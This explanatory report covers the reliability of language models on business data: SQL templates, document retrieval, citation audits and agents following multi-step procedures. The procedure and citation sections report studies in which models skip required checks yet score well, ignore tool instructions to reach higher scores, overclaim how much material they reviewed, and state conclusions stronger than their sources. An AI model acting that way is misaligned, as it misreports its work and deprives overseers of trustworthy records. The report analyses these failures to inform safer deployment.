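Ai counted both kinds of failure on the same fictional insurer's database, which shows why a compiler helps. One table links people to policies, and only a short code records whether each person is the holder, the selling agent or the underwriter. A query that omits the code can report agents as customers. In Ai's system, software lists possible meanings and routes through the tables for each question, the model can choose only from that list, and the software adds the code. Over 114 runs (38 questions, three times each), the system gave 113 right answers, one refusal and no wrong answers. The same model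 writing SQL from the schema gave 78 right answers, 29 wrong ones and seven that a judge model rated as right only because of a coincidence in the data.

Those figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because Ai developed it while looking at the benchmark and removed six questions after seeing results. With all 44 questions included, the system answered 38 correctly every time, while direct SQL did so for 22. The model writing SQL directly also had no definitions of the data, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the compiler and how much from having those definitions.

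In Pillai's test, a model given exact definitions in the prompt got the metrics right but broke the rules about who may see which rows on 35–47% of questions. When software checked each query for the required filter and sent faulty ones back, there were no violations, but the system used about five times as many tokens as direct SQL and took 1.3 times as long. The absence of violations is partly explained by the scoring, which used the same checks that guarded the system. Access rules still belong in software, because code can decide whether a query contains the required filter. Deciding whether a request uses an undefined metric takes judgement, and even the strongest model in the test made mistakes there.

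### Keeping the model away from the value

*Never the Number* (Zhelun Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter design, drawing on a system that Wu led at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff who could not read SQL used that system to ask about sales and stock. Under Wu's rule, a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. A language model can therefore work on the question and the wording of the reply, but everything that determines the figure has to follow fixed rules.

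Four components turn a request into a query. Suppose a manager types "sales Leeds". An interpreter, which may be a language model, records the measure and the city, which are definite, and leaves the rest blank. An elicitor, which may also be a language model, asks the manager which week. A grounder then compares the completed request with question templates that people have written in advance, such as "What were the sales in [city] in [week]?" It must return an exact match or a failure, never the nearest fit. If there is a match, a compiler turns it into SQL, and the same question always gives the same query. Neither the grounder nor the compiler may contain a generative model.

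Before the compiler runs, the user reads a confirmation, for example "Total sales of paid orders in Leeds, Monday 23 to Sunday 29 November. Is that right?" If she wanted the past seven days, she can say so before any figure appears. Wu estimates that reading the sentence takes about two seconds, which makes it one of the quickest checks for somebody who can't read a query.

The confirmation wouldn't have caught the double-counted order in Bristol. Only the template's author could have prevented that, by getting the join right, and Wu accepts that a badly written template causes silent errors. The design still requires trust, but in the writing of the template, a fixed rule that an analyst can test and correct. Users may also agree to a confirmation without reading it, and it can leave out the detail that matters. Finance staff, for instance, need to see the accounting basis, and a sentence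 that gives only the account and the month would reassure them without good reason.

Abstention means a system declines to answer when it can't do so reliably. Many systems produce an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and withhold it if the estimate is low (covered in a later section). Wu's system declines when no template fits the request, so it needs no estimate. It can also detect requests that have no single right answer. For example, some shops belonged to two store classes, so a combined total for both classes in one city would count those shops twice. A model writing SQL would probably return that total, but Wu's system prompted the user to query one class at a time.

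The system could answer only the questions its few thousand templates covered, and people had to write each template. Wu's team spent about a year on the core before the two years in production. When nothing matched, users got a list of the nearest questions the system could answer, which is of little use to an analyst investigating something new. Even users who knew exactly what they wanted had to confirm it.

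The team did not measure the size of this drawback or record what share of requests the system answered directly, answered after a follow-up question, or declined. The case study also reports no accuracy figures. Wu concedes that nobody has directly tested the central claim that visible refusals serve users better than fluent but wrong answers. Such a test would count how often users notice a wrong answer.

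Towards the end of the project, Apple's team moved to a system in which a model looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes the SQL itself. Wu regards this as consistent with the original idea, because the database still does the arithmetic and the log of lookups provides a partial record. That seems generous, since a model that picks the wrong column changes the value, which the rule forbids, and Wu also lists fluent wrong answers as the way the newer system fails. The team may have switched because the refusals had become too much of a problem, or only because models had improved. The case study gives no figures for either system, so we can't tell which from it.

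### Commands, and languages smaller than SQL

Wu extends the rule to commands: a model may influence which action a system proposes, but not which one it executes. If the manager types "cancel the Bristol order", the model could fill in a fixed cancellation command with the number 103. She would read the order number and amount and confirm, and ordinary software would do the rest. If the company has no such command, the system refuses and does not improvise something similar. Wu has not built this and offers it as a hypothesis. The case for confirmation is stronger here than with figures, since a later report can correct a wrong total but may not be able to undo a cancelled order. (Letting a model carry out a whole procedure by itself is a different matter, which a later section takes up.)

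Commands of this kind form a very small language. A domain-specific language (DSL) is designed for a single kind of task, and *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that models write such languages more reliably than general-purpose ones. Its author built a tool that makes slides from short specifications. When a user asks for a slide with a certain diagram and title, a model writes a few lines naming them, and the tool draws the slide. There are few valid ways to write those lines, so a few examples are enough to teach the model the format. A validator can reject a faulty specification and return an error message in terms of the task, which the model can use to correct the specification. The advantage shrinks as the language grows, and someone has to design and maintain the language.

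SQL is domain-specific but very large, so some companies put a smaller language in front of it. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, describes one from the software company Bodo. Software drafts a file once from the database, listing the links between tables. The model writes expressions such as "the premiums of this policy", and a compiler adds the joins. If the model refers to a link that does not exist, the compiler reports an error before any query reaches the database. On dbt Labs' 11 questions, the system answered correctly in all 220 runs, without the extra tables that dbt Labs had to add.

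The score still covers only 11 questions, all public, and the post cites 98.2% as dbt Labs' best result when GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 100% with dbt's layer. The system also generates several versions of a query and compares their results, so the score doesn't show how much the small language achieved by itself. Each answer took about 11 calls to the model and cost 1.5 cents in total. The model still chooses which links to follow, and in some cases it chose different ones from run to run, although Muller-Molina argues that it can't get a join wrong because it never writes one.

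### Where the interface works well

The strict designs are worth using when the reader can't check the query, the same kinds of question keep coming up and a wrong figure does more harm than a refusal. Wu gives these as conditions for the Apple design, and Ai adds that the company's definitions need to be stable. Store managers who ask about sales, stock and returns every week meet all of these conditions. For their questions, a semantic layer or a set of templates, with a confirmation before each answer, can make errors rare and most failures visible. The remaining errors come from wrong definitions, wrong templates and users who occasionally confirm without checking carefully. Writing the definitions is a one-time task, like writing the invoice rules, and it is worth doing only if people ask the questions often enough. In Wu's system, the first few hundred templates provided most of the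 coverage.

An analyst who reads SQL is better off with a model that writes its own queries. She can check them herself, and her next question often depends on the last answer, so a fixed list would mostly get in her way. Written definitions are probably still worth providing, given how much they helped in the Cube test.

Many companies have both kinds of user. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for board reports and auditors, and direct SQL for exploration. Wu would send a question to a model only when no template fits. Managers who have learned to trust the governed answers may trust the others too, unless the interface clearly marks them. Wu considers how to do that without undermining confidence in both an unsolved problem.

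The interface works badly when people haven't agreed on what the terms mean. If sales and finance count returns differently, the compiler will apply one definition, and the department that uses the other will misread the result. The two departments need to agree on a definition before anyone connects a model to the database. After that, the questions the system refuses show which terms to define next, and Wu advises counting them from the first day.

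## Finding and summarising documents, and checking the citations

Much of a company's information is in policies, contracts, emails and chat messages rather than database tables. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) simulates a technology company with about 500,000 documents, of which nearly four fifths are chat messages and emails and 1% are official wiki pages. A language model can help employees find the right document and can also summarise it. Summaries are riskier, because the employee relies on the model to pick the right passage and report it correctly instead of reading the document's own words.

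### Finding a passage that shares no words with the question

Suppose an employee asks, "How much can I spend on a hotel?", and the travel policy contains the line "Overnight accommodation: maximum £140". A keyword search misses that line because it shares no words with the question. The search may return "The conference hotel has a free gym" instead.

Semantic search, also called vector search, compares texts by meaning. Software first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It turns the user's question into a vector too, and the software returns the passages with the closest vectors, for example the nearest ten.

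The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors scaled to length 1, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_dp_d$$

If the vectors had only two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.6), the accommodation line (0.6, 0.8) and the gym line (1, 0). The accommodation line scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the gym line scores 0.80, so the accommodation line ranks first, although only the gym line contains the word "hotel".

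The software returns the nearest ten passages even if none of them answers the question. Many systems rely on the language model to detect when this happens.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Suppose ten of a company's supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice, and a search returns eight contracts, six of which have the clause. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%.

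A longer list of results usually improves recall and worsens precision. If the search returned 20 contracts, including nine of the ten that had the clause, recall would be 90% and precision 45%.

The user can work out precision by opening the eight contracts. Recall is much harder to judge, because the four missing contracts are not on the list. This hardly matters for the hotel question, since one document is enough and the employee knows at once if it isn't there. But for a request such as "all contracts that let the supplier raise prices", the user may not notice that contracts are missing. The only way to measure recall is to run the search on a collection that somebody has already read in full.

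### What vector search misses

Document search often handles codes poorly. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), which describes a research assistant for climate science, reports that embedding search mixes up identifiers that differ by a few characters. The same can happen with invoice and part numbers.

Negation causes trouble for search because a statement and its opposite concern the same subject. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, reversed a single claim in each of many documents and compared how search programs scored the original and the altered copy. For example, they changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count returns to normal after an infection to one that it often stays high. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, keyword search scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two embedding models, the kind used for vector search, did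 so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Keyword search doesn't process the meaning of "not" either; its scores change because the words do. Someone who uses vector search to look for suppliers that have *not* passed a security review should expect many results for suppliers that have.

Requests for every document that meets some condition run into a mathematical limit as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long vectors must be if a search is to be able to return any group of k documents out of n. Each group needs its own query vector, and those vectors must lie a minimum distance apart, so they run out of room. If every document in the group must outscore all the others by at least 2γ, the number of entries d in each vector must satisfy

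$$d \;\geq\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With a million passages and a score gap of 0.2, each vector needs at least 425 numbers for a search to be able to return any set of 100 passages, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The 425 and 3,296 are minimums from a formula, and more may be needed in practice. In a test with 100 documents, vectors fitted directly to the right answers, which is the best possible case, needed more than 18 numbers to return any pair, while the formula requires four.

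Real embedding models do worse than the limit implies. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, then asked 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two right answers. The best embedding models of 2025 struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their first 100 results, while keyword search was nearly perfect. None of the embedding models solved a version with only 46 profiles, which vectors of 12 numbers can represent in principle. The result reversed when the team replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", which lowered the keyword score by 89% and one leading embedding model's by 39%.

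A vector also records a passage's topic much better than its source. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) indexed half a million passages on business risks from the annual reports of 5,210 US companies. On questions whose answer lay in one company's report, vector search succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts, because many companies describe the same risks in almost the same words. A system that first looked up the company in a network of linked records succeeded in all 15.

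Some of Amin's questions could not be answered from any single passage. For example, listing the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where a certain person is a director requires facts from three kinds of document. The surname in the hardest question appears in none of the 5,210 risk sections, so a better embedding model would not help. The test has one author, one language model and only 20 questions, but the reason for the failures should apply to any company whose contracts follow a template. Sun and colleagues found that documents at Onyx, the software company where most of them work, had an average similarity of 0.83 to their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.69 for a collection of web pages.

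### Combining the two kinds of search

Vector search can miss codes and keyword search can miss synonyms, so the usual remedy is to run both and merge the results. *ESOFinder* (2026), a search tool for an observatory's technical documentation, sends each question to a vector search and to BM25, a long-established keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. A slower model then reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages.

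Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge two lists using ranks instead of raw scores. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in. A passage that ranks first in the keyword list and fifth in the vector list scores 1/61 + 1/65, or 0.032, about twice as much as a passage that ranks second in one list and is missing from the other.

Combining keyword search with vector search improves results modestly. In a test of product search, *Hybrid Product Search Without the Copy* (2026) reports a ranking score (from 0 to 1, for the first ten results) of 0.361 for the combination, 0.350 for vectors alone and 0.308 for keywords alone. *PILLAR* (2026) cites a 2024 result from Anthropic, in which adding keyword search cut the share of passages missing from the top 20 from 3.7% to 2.9%.

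Merging doesn't supply the facts that a vector leaves out, such as the company, the date and whether a newer version exists. Those belong in ordinary database fields, so that software can filter by fixed rules before any search by meaning. To find all contracts that meet some condition, a company with a few hundred contracts can skip the search and have a model read each one. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly.

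### From found passages to a written answer

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a language model to the search. Software puts the passages that the search returned into the model's input with the question, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. With "maximum £140" in the input, the model is far more likely to answer with that figure. Research agents, which vendors often sell as "deep research", repeat this cycle many times and produce a long report with many links.

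An answer of this kind can be wrong because the search didn't find the right passage. If the search returns last year's travel policy, the model can only give last year's limit.

A model can also run a successful search and then not use what it found. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March. Across the whole test with its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases where it searched, and relied on the short extracts shown under each search result.

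The team then gave the same search results to Luna and six setups of open models. Answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Supplying the page directly helped most models. On 50 claims about sport, the open model Gemma 4 accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when the page was in its input. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page supplied.

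A model can claim more than a passage supports. If the policy allows "£200 in Paris with a director's approval", the answer "£200 in Paris" leaves out the required approval. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured this in reports by seven systems on four sets of research questions. They extracted each report's main conclusions, then had one AI agent collect supporting evidence from the cited documents and another collect evidence against or limiting each conclusion. A judge model scored the gap between the conclusion and the evidence from 1 (none) to 5.

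| System | Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence (score 3 or more) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The ranges cover the four question sets. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's material findings. However, the two annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often.

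Part of the cause is again that the systems don't open most of the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone achieved much less. A company that builds its own system can make both changes, though the inputs will be longer.

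### What audits of citations have found

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) describes a 2023 audit of four AI search engines that is still a useful baseline. The audit found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

Dead links are the easiest failure to measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten models and agents of 2025 and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of 3% to 13% of all the links. This suggests that the models had invented most of those addresses, though a few may have existed because the archive is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the worst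 rates and also cited the most links, 113 per question.

Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a link works and let them correct their own answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites block automated visitors. A much smaller model also used the program, but kept proposing addresses that the program had just rejected.

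A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, tested 14 models by having them write reports on 130 research questions. Software matched each claim to its link, fetched the page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

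Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and page visits two models could make before writing. These are the shares of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, although the links still worked and stayed on topic. The PwC team attributes the fall to too much material overwhelming the models when they combine it. Their method may exaggerate the fall, because the software assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, including sentences the model may not have meant to attribute to that page. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Even so, a buyer shouldn't take the number of sources in a report as a sign of its quality.

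Citation error rates look much lower on short factual questions. In the controlled test by Walters and colleagues, between 1% and 9% of answers carried a citation that contradicted them. They counted only contradictions on one checked fact, whereas Onweller and colleagues checked every claim in a long report and also failed claims that the cited page didn't mention. A model is much more likely to cite correctly when it looks up one fact in one document than when it combines a hundred pages.

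The largest audit, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), also checked whether sources were suitable. It collected 761,495 citations from ten models' answers to questions from online expert communities. A judge model found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the source or had no basis in it, and that 27.1% led to the wrong kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misreported 42% of what it cited, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30% of the time and misreported 12%. A comparable error inside a company is citing a colleague's chat message instead of the signed policy.

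In 2024, researchers at Stanford found that legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real legal material before they answer, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions. Rao and colleagues cite much higher rates, 58% to 88%, for general models answering without such a search, although the questions were different. The 2026 audits described here tested general assistants on public web pages, not those legal products, and the 2024 range is a poor guide to how the current versions perform. A law firm considering one should test it on questions its own lawyers have already answered.

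### A test on 102 known articles

Recall is hard to measure because somebody has to know all the relevant documents. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) had such a list from a review Schultz had already published. The review covered every article they could find that uses the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. They found 102 articles, 18 of which discussed the Spanish plume in depth.

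Five AI tools searched for the articles in July and August 2026. The best found 42, the worst seven, and all five together 57. Much of the shortfall came from a lack of access. When two coding agents searched again through a university library login, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Some publishers' websites had blocked the agents, and one publisher stored its older articles as scanned images with no searchable text. A company's archive can have the same gaps if the search tool lacks permission to read some folders or if old contracts exist only as scanned images.

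The researchers then gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the topic in depth. All three identified the 18 that did, for a recall of 100%, but they also included 34 to 66 of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing, so their precision was 21% to 35%.

In one study, Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM copied text much more reliably than they judged it. Codex and Claude Code supplied 201 quotations between them, all word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. Two experts found the essays that the tools then wrote mostly accurate but thought they offered little insight. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus" although the instructions forbade claiming any consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. The study covers one topic with one run per tool, so the ranking of the tools means little, but all three were better at copying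 than at judging.

### Why a list of documents is safer than an answer

When an assistant returns a list of documents, the model decides which ones the employee sees, but the employee reads the original text. Wu's rule for database queries similarly lets a model influence the question but never the value returned. An employee who opens the travel policy sees "with a director's approval" even if a model would have left it out. An irrelevant document wastes a minute of reading, but the employee can recognise that it is irrelevant.

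An employee who gets a written answer sees the model's sentence first and may never see the document. Seo and colleagues state that users rarely check cited pages, although they did not measure this. Links can make matters worse because they look like evidence that somebody has already checked the answer.

None of the audits compared people who received lists with people who received answers, so the case for lists is based on where the errors arise. A list can leave out the right document, just as an answer can, and opening ten documents takes longer than reading one paragraph. If people would otherwise read nothing, a flawed summary may be better.

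A company can have the model select passages and ordinary software copy them word for word into the reply, each with its title, date and a link to the page. For larger jobs, Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking for a table as well as an essay, with one row per document and columns for the quotation and the page number. A script can then look up every quotation. This would suit a search for price clauses in contracts, since a lawyer could read 20 quotations in the time it takes to read one contract.

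### Checking one cited answer

Suppose the assistant replies, "In Paris you can spend up to £200 a night on a hotel", and cites page 4 of the travel policy. An employee can check this answer with three questions.

**Does the source exist?** The checker can find out by opening the document itself, not the assistant's preview of it. If there is no link, they can search for the title in the company's files. The date and owner also need checking, because the document may be a withdrawn policy. Some consultancies embarrassed themselves by skipping this easy step and publishing reports with invented references (covered in a later section). For web links, a program like the one by Rao and colleagues can do most of this work.

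To check that a document contains the cited passage, a reader can search it for the figure or a distinctive phrase. If the answer only paraphrases, the reader can ask the assistant for the exact words and search for those. It's best to search the whole document, because 52 of the 94 quotations that NotebookLM copied correctly were not on the page it gave. The words also have to be in the document that the assistant named. NotebookLM attributed one sentence to a published article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

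**Does the passage support the claim?** The reader can check by reading the passage in context and comparing its details with the claim: who it applies to, how much, when, on what conditions and with how much certainty. Here the policy reads "£200 in Paris with a director's approval", so the answer is wrong for anyone without that approval. Words such as "always", "ensures" and "proves" in an answer need extra checking, since Singha Roy and colleagues found that models often drop the conditions attached to a result or join separate findings into a conclusion that appears in no source. If an answer draws on several documents, they may support each part of it but not the conclusion drawn from combining them.

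Asking the assistant again is a poor substitute for these questions. Martinez cites a 45-day study of four AI search engines in which repeated runs of the same question shared only about 34% to 42% of their sources, so a second answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the truth. An employee who needs to show later what an answer relied on should save the document, not just the link.

The three questions can't reveal a document the search missed, so before a costly decision it's worth running one separate search for a later version or an exception. For the hotel, the whole check takes a couple of minutes. For a research report with 113 links, it would take more than five and a half hours at three minutes a link, so a reader has to choose the few claims the decision depends on and check those.

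## Giving a model rules, arithmetic and multi-step work

A database or a source supports the answer when a model writes a query or finds a document, but not when the model itself applies a rule, adds up a column or takes a case through a ten-step procedure. The result may well be right, since current models are good at all of these, but nobody can tell from the finished answer how the model reached it.

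### Models as workers in a business process

Business process management means describing a company's work as a sequence of steps, assigning each step to a person or program, then running and improving the sequence. Companies often draw the steps in a standard notation called BPMN, and software called a process engine passes each case from one step to the next. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) explain that until now a person or a script did each step. The company trusted the person's judgement and reviewed it later, and it could compare the script's output with a specification. When a language model does the step, its output can meet the specification and still be wrong.

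Their example comes from drug manufacturing. When a contaminated raw material arrives, somebody has to classify the incident as minor, major or critical, and the company must notify the regulator if it is critical. If a model does the classifying, the engine can confirm that the step took place, that the answer is one of the three permitted words and that "critical" led to a notification, but not that the model chose the right word. The three researchers, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, would let the engine alone decide which step comes next. That rules out skipped approvals and steps in the wrong order, but a company would still need separate checks for wrong content. The researchers have not tested the design, which resembles the strict database designs in which fixed software decides what runs.

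Models can also help draw the process diagram. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on turning written descriptions into BPMN diagrams. The models did well on notation and readability, but human experts were somewhat better at capturing what the description meant, and the models often failed to produce a valid file. *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (Kumar, Zhao and Dobariya, 2025) tested four chat models on a mortgage-approval diagram with planted mistakes. OpenAI's o3 scored 15 out of 15, while the other three scored 4, 5 and 9 and reported errors that did not exist. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a mistake in the diagram affects every case that passes through it, so an expert should read it once before anything runs.

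### Right answers without the checks

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) is the largest test of how well models follow procedures. It covers 15,475 trials on 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. The trials used three large models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5) and one small one (Ministral 3 8B), all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Each model had simulated software tools for the look-ups and checks that the procedure required.

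In the first setup, the model received the whole procedure at the start and worked through it alone. One procedure, "know your business", verifies a company that wants to become a customer. These are the results on its 90 cases, with the second setup, which releases the procedure one step at a time, alongside:

| Model | Whole procedure: right answers | Of these, most checks skipped | One step at a time: right answers | Of these, most checks skipped |
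|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

Although the models had the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers lacked proper verification. Schabert and Peters call these answers ungrounded. The paper's introduction describes them as answers given without any of the prescribed checks, but the measure flags any run that used fewer than half of the expected tools, so the model may have made a check or two in some of these runs.

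An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model ran the checks, because it compares only the final answer with the expected one. Suppose 100 companies apply and five are frauds. A model that approves every company without checking scores 95%, and so does one that runs every check, catches all five frauds and wrongly rejects five honest companies. The first model would be useless to a bank that wanted the checks done.

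In one case, DeepSeek scored higher when it ignored an instruction to use a tool. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse-inspection procedure from their results after discovering that its barcode tool disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek received one step at a time, it used the tool as instructed and scored 45%. When it received the whole procedure, it read the barcode result from the case data instead of using the tool, and scored 57%. Similar shortcuts may also explain some of the right answers in the customer procedure, where the case data could have revealed the result.

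*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap between result and procedure. It tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The models reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. In one task, a customer disputes an unauthorised payment and the bank wants written confirmation. US rules then require the bank to tell the customer this and give an address. An agent can file the same dispute whether or not it has given this notice. The standard is strict, since one failed item of any importance fails the whole run. A model judged the wording of the conversations. The 13.8% is not an estimate of how often a real bank would break the law.

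A company that cares about the procedure therefore has to check the record of what happened, because the agent's own account is a poor substitute. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, argues that any process requirement must rest on observable evidence, such as retrieved sources, tool calls or changed records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found, in 1,200 runs with six models, that agents that had reviewed only part of the material gave misleading reports of how much they had covered. Passing some of the reading to other agents increased coverage, but reports on partial reviews were still misleading.

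### One step at a time

In the second setup, a server holds the procedure and sends the model one instruction at a time. The model carries out each instruction and returns a short record of what it did before the server sends the next. The model can't skip ahead because it hasn't seen the later instructions. This setup cut ungrounded answers from 2.1–4.5% of all trials, depending on the model, to 0.2–0.3%. It also leaves a log that an auditor can read step by step.

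In exchange, the share of right answers, grounded or not, fell for the stronger models, by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, 3.8 for Kimi and 4.7 for GLM 5. On the customer procedure, DeepSeek's right answers fell from 73 to 35, because the shortcuts disappeared and the checks did not lead it to the right answer any more often. But for Ministral, the small model, right answers with the steps behind them rose from 61.0% to 67.5% of trials, since it had often failed to follow the full text.

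Running a procedure one step at a time reduced accuracy most in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to see later steps to choose well. Grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points on classifying videos, but rose by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, a procedure that models given the full text had mostly failed to follow. Running one step at a time also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the system resends the growing conversation to the model at every step.

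A faulty procedure does more harm under this arrangement because the model follows it exactly. One step in a customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. In pilot runs, accuracy was 14 points lower than with the full text. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, an AI agent reordered the step within a minute, and the gap shrank to four points.

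Ungrounded answers nearly disappeared partly because the server withholds each step until the model reports on the last, as Schabert and Peters acknowledge. Their measure records only which tools a model called, so a model that called a tool and ignored the result would pass. When they required models to call every expected tool instead of half, GLM 5 and Kimi followed the procedure slightly less often with step-by-step delivery than without it. They also used the step records to correct the procedures and then reported results on the same tasks, which favours the new setup. They simulated the tools and did not test the leading closed models.

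The choice depends on whether the company needs the checks done or only a correct result. In an identity check, a correct answer is worth very little if the model skipped the checks, so the loss of accuracy is mostly a loss of answers that were right by luck. If only the result matters and someone can test it, giving a strong model the whole procedure is cheaper and slightly more accurate.

### Sums and fixed rules

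A model can work out a sum by predicting digits or by calling a calculator, and it doesn't always choose the calculator. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. All 58 had received a perfect score, but 48 broke at least one rule of procedure. In 11 instances, the model did arithmetic in its text although its instructions required a calculation tool. In one of these, it wrote "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct, so the run still got a perfect score.

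The best current models rarely get simple sums wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy and allowed no tools. The questions come in groups of four versions that differ only in details such as names or the order of clauses. On mathematical and rule-following questions, the best nine models got every version right on all four tries in 83% to 98% of groups. These results depend on the model taking time to reason. When the team switched Gemini 4 Carbon from its high reasoning setting to the low one, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, so a company that picks the cheaper setting may get much less accurate answers than it expected from the published results. The small, cheap models also sometimes worked out the right result and then wrote a different one as their answer. This happened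 in 42 of 132 errors in simple text procedures, nearly all of them by such models.

Accepting even a 2% failure rate makes little sense for a task that ordinary software does perfectly. A rule such as "refunds over £500 need a manager's approval" takes one line of code. The model is useful before that step, for reading a rambling email and finding the amount and the reason for the refund. A clerk can check both against the email in seconds, and the code then gives the same decision whenever the input is the same.

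### Twenty steps at 98%

Small error rates grow quickly when one step follows another. If every step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^n$$

For twenty steps at 98% this is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 67%. One case in three goes wrong somewhere.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
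|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To finish 95% of twenty-step cases correctly, a model would need to get each step right more than 99.7% of the time. A pilot that tests each step on 50 cases is too small to distinguish 99.7% accuracy from 98%.

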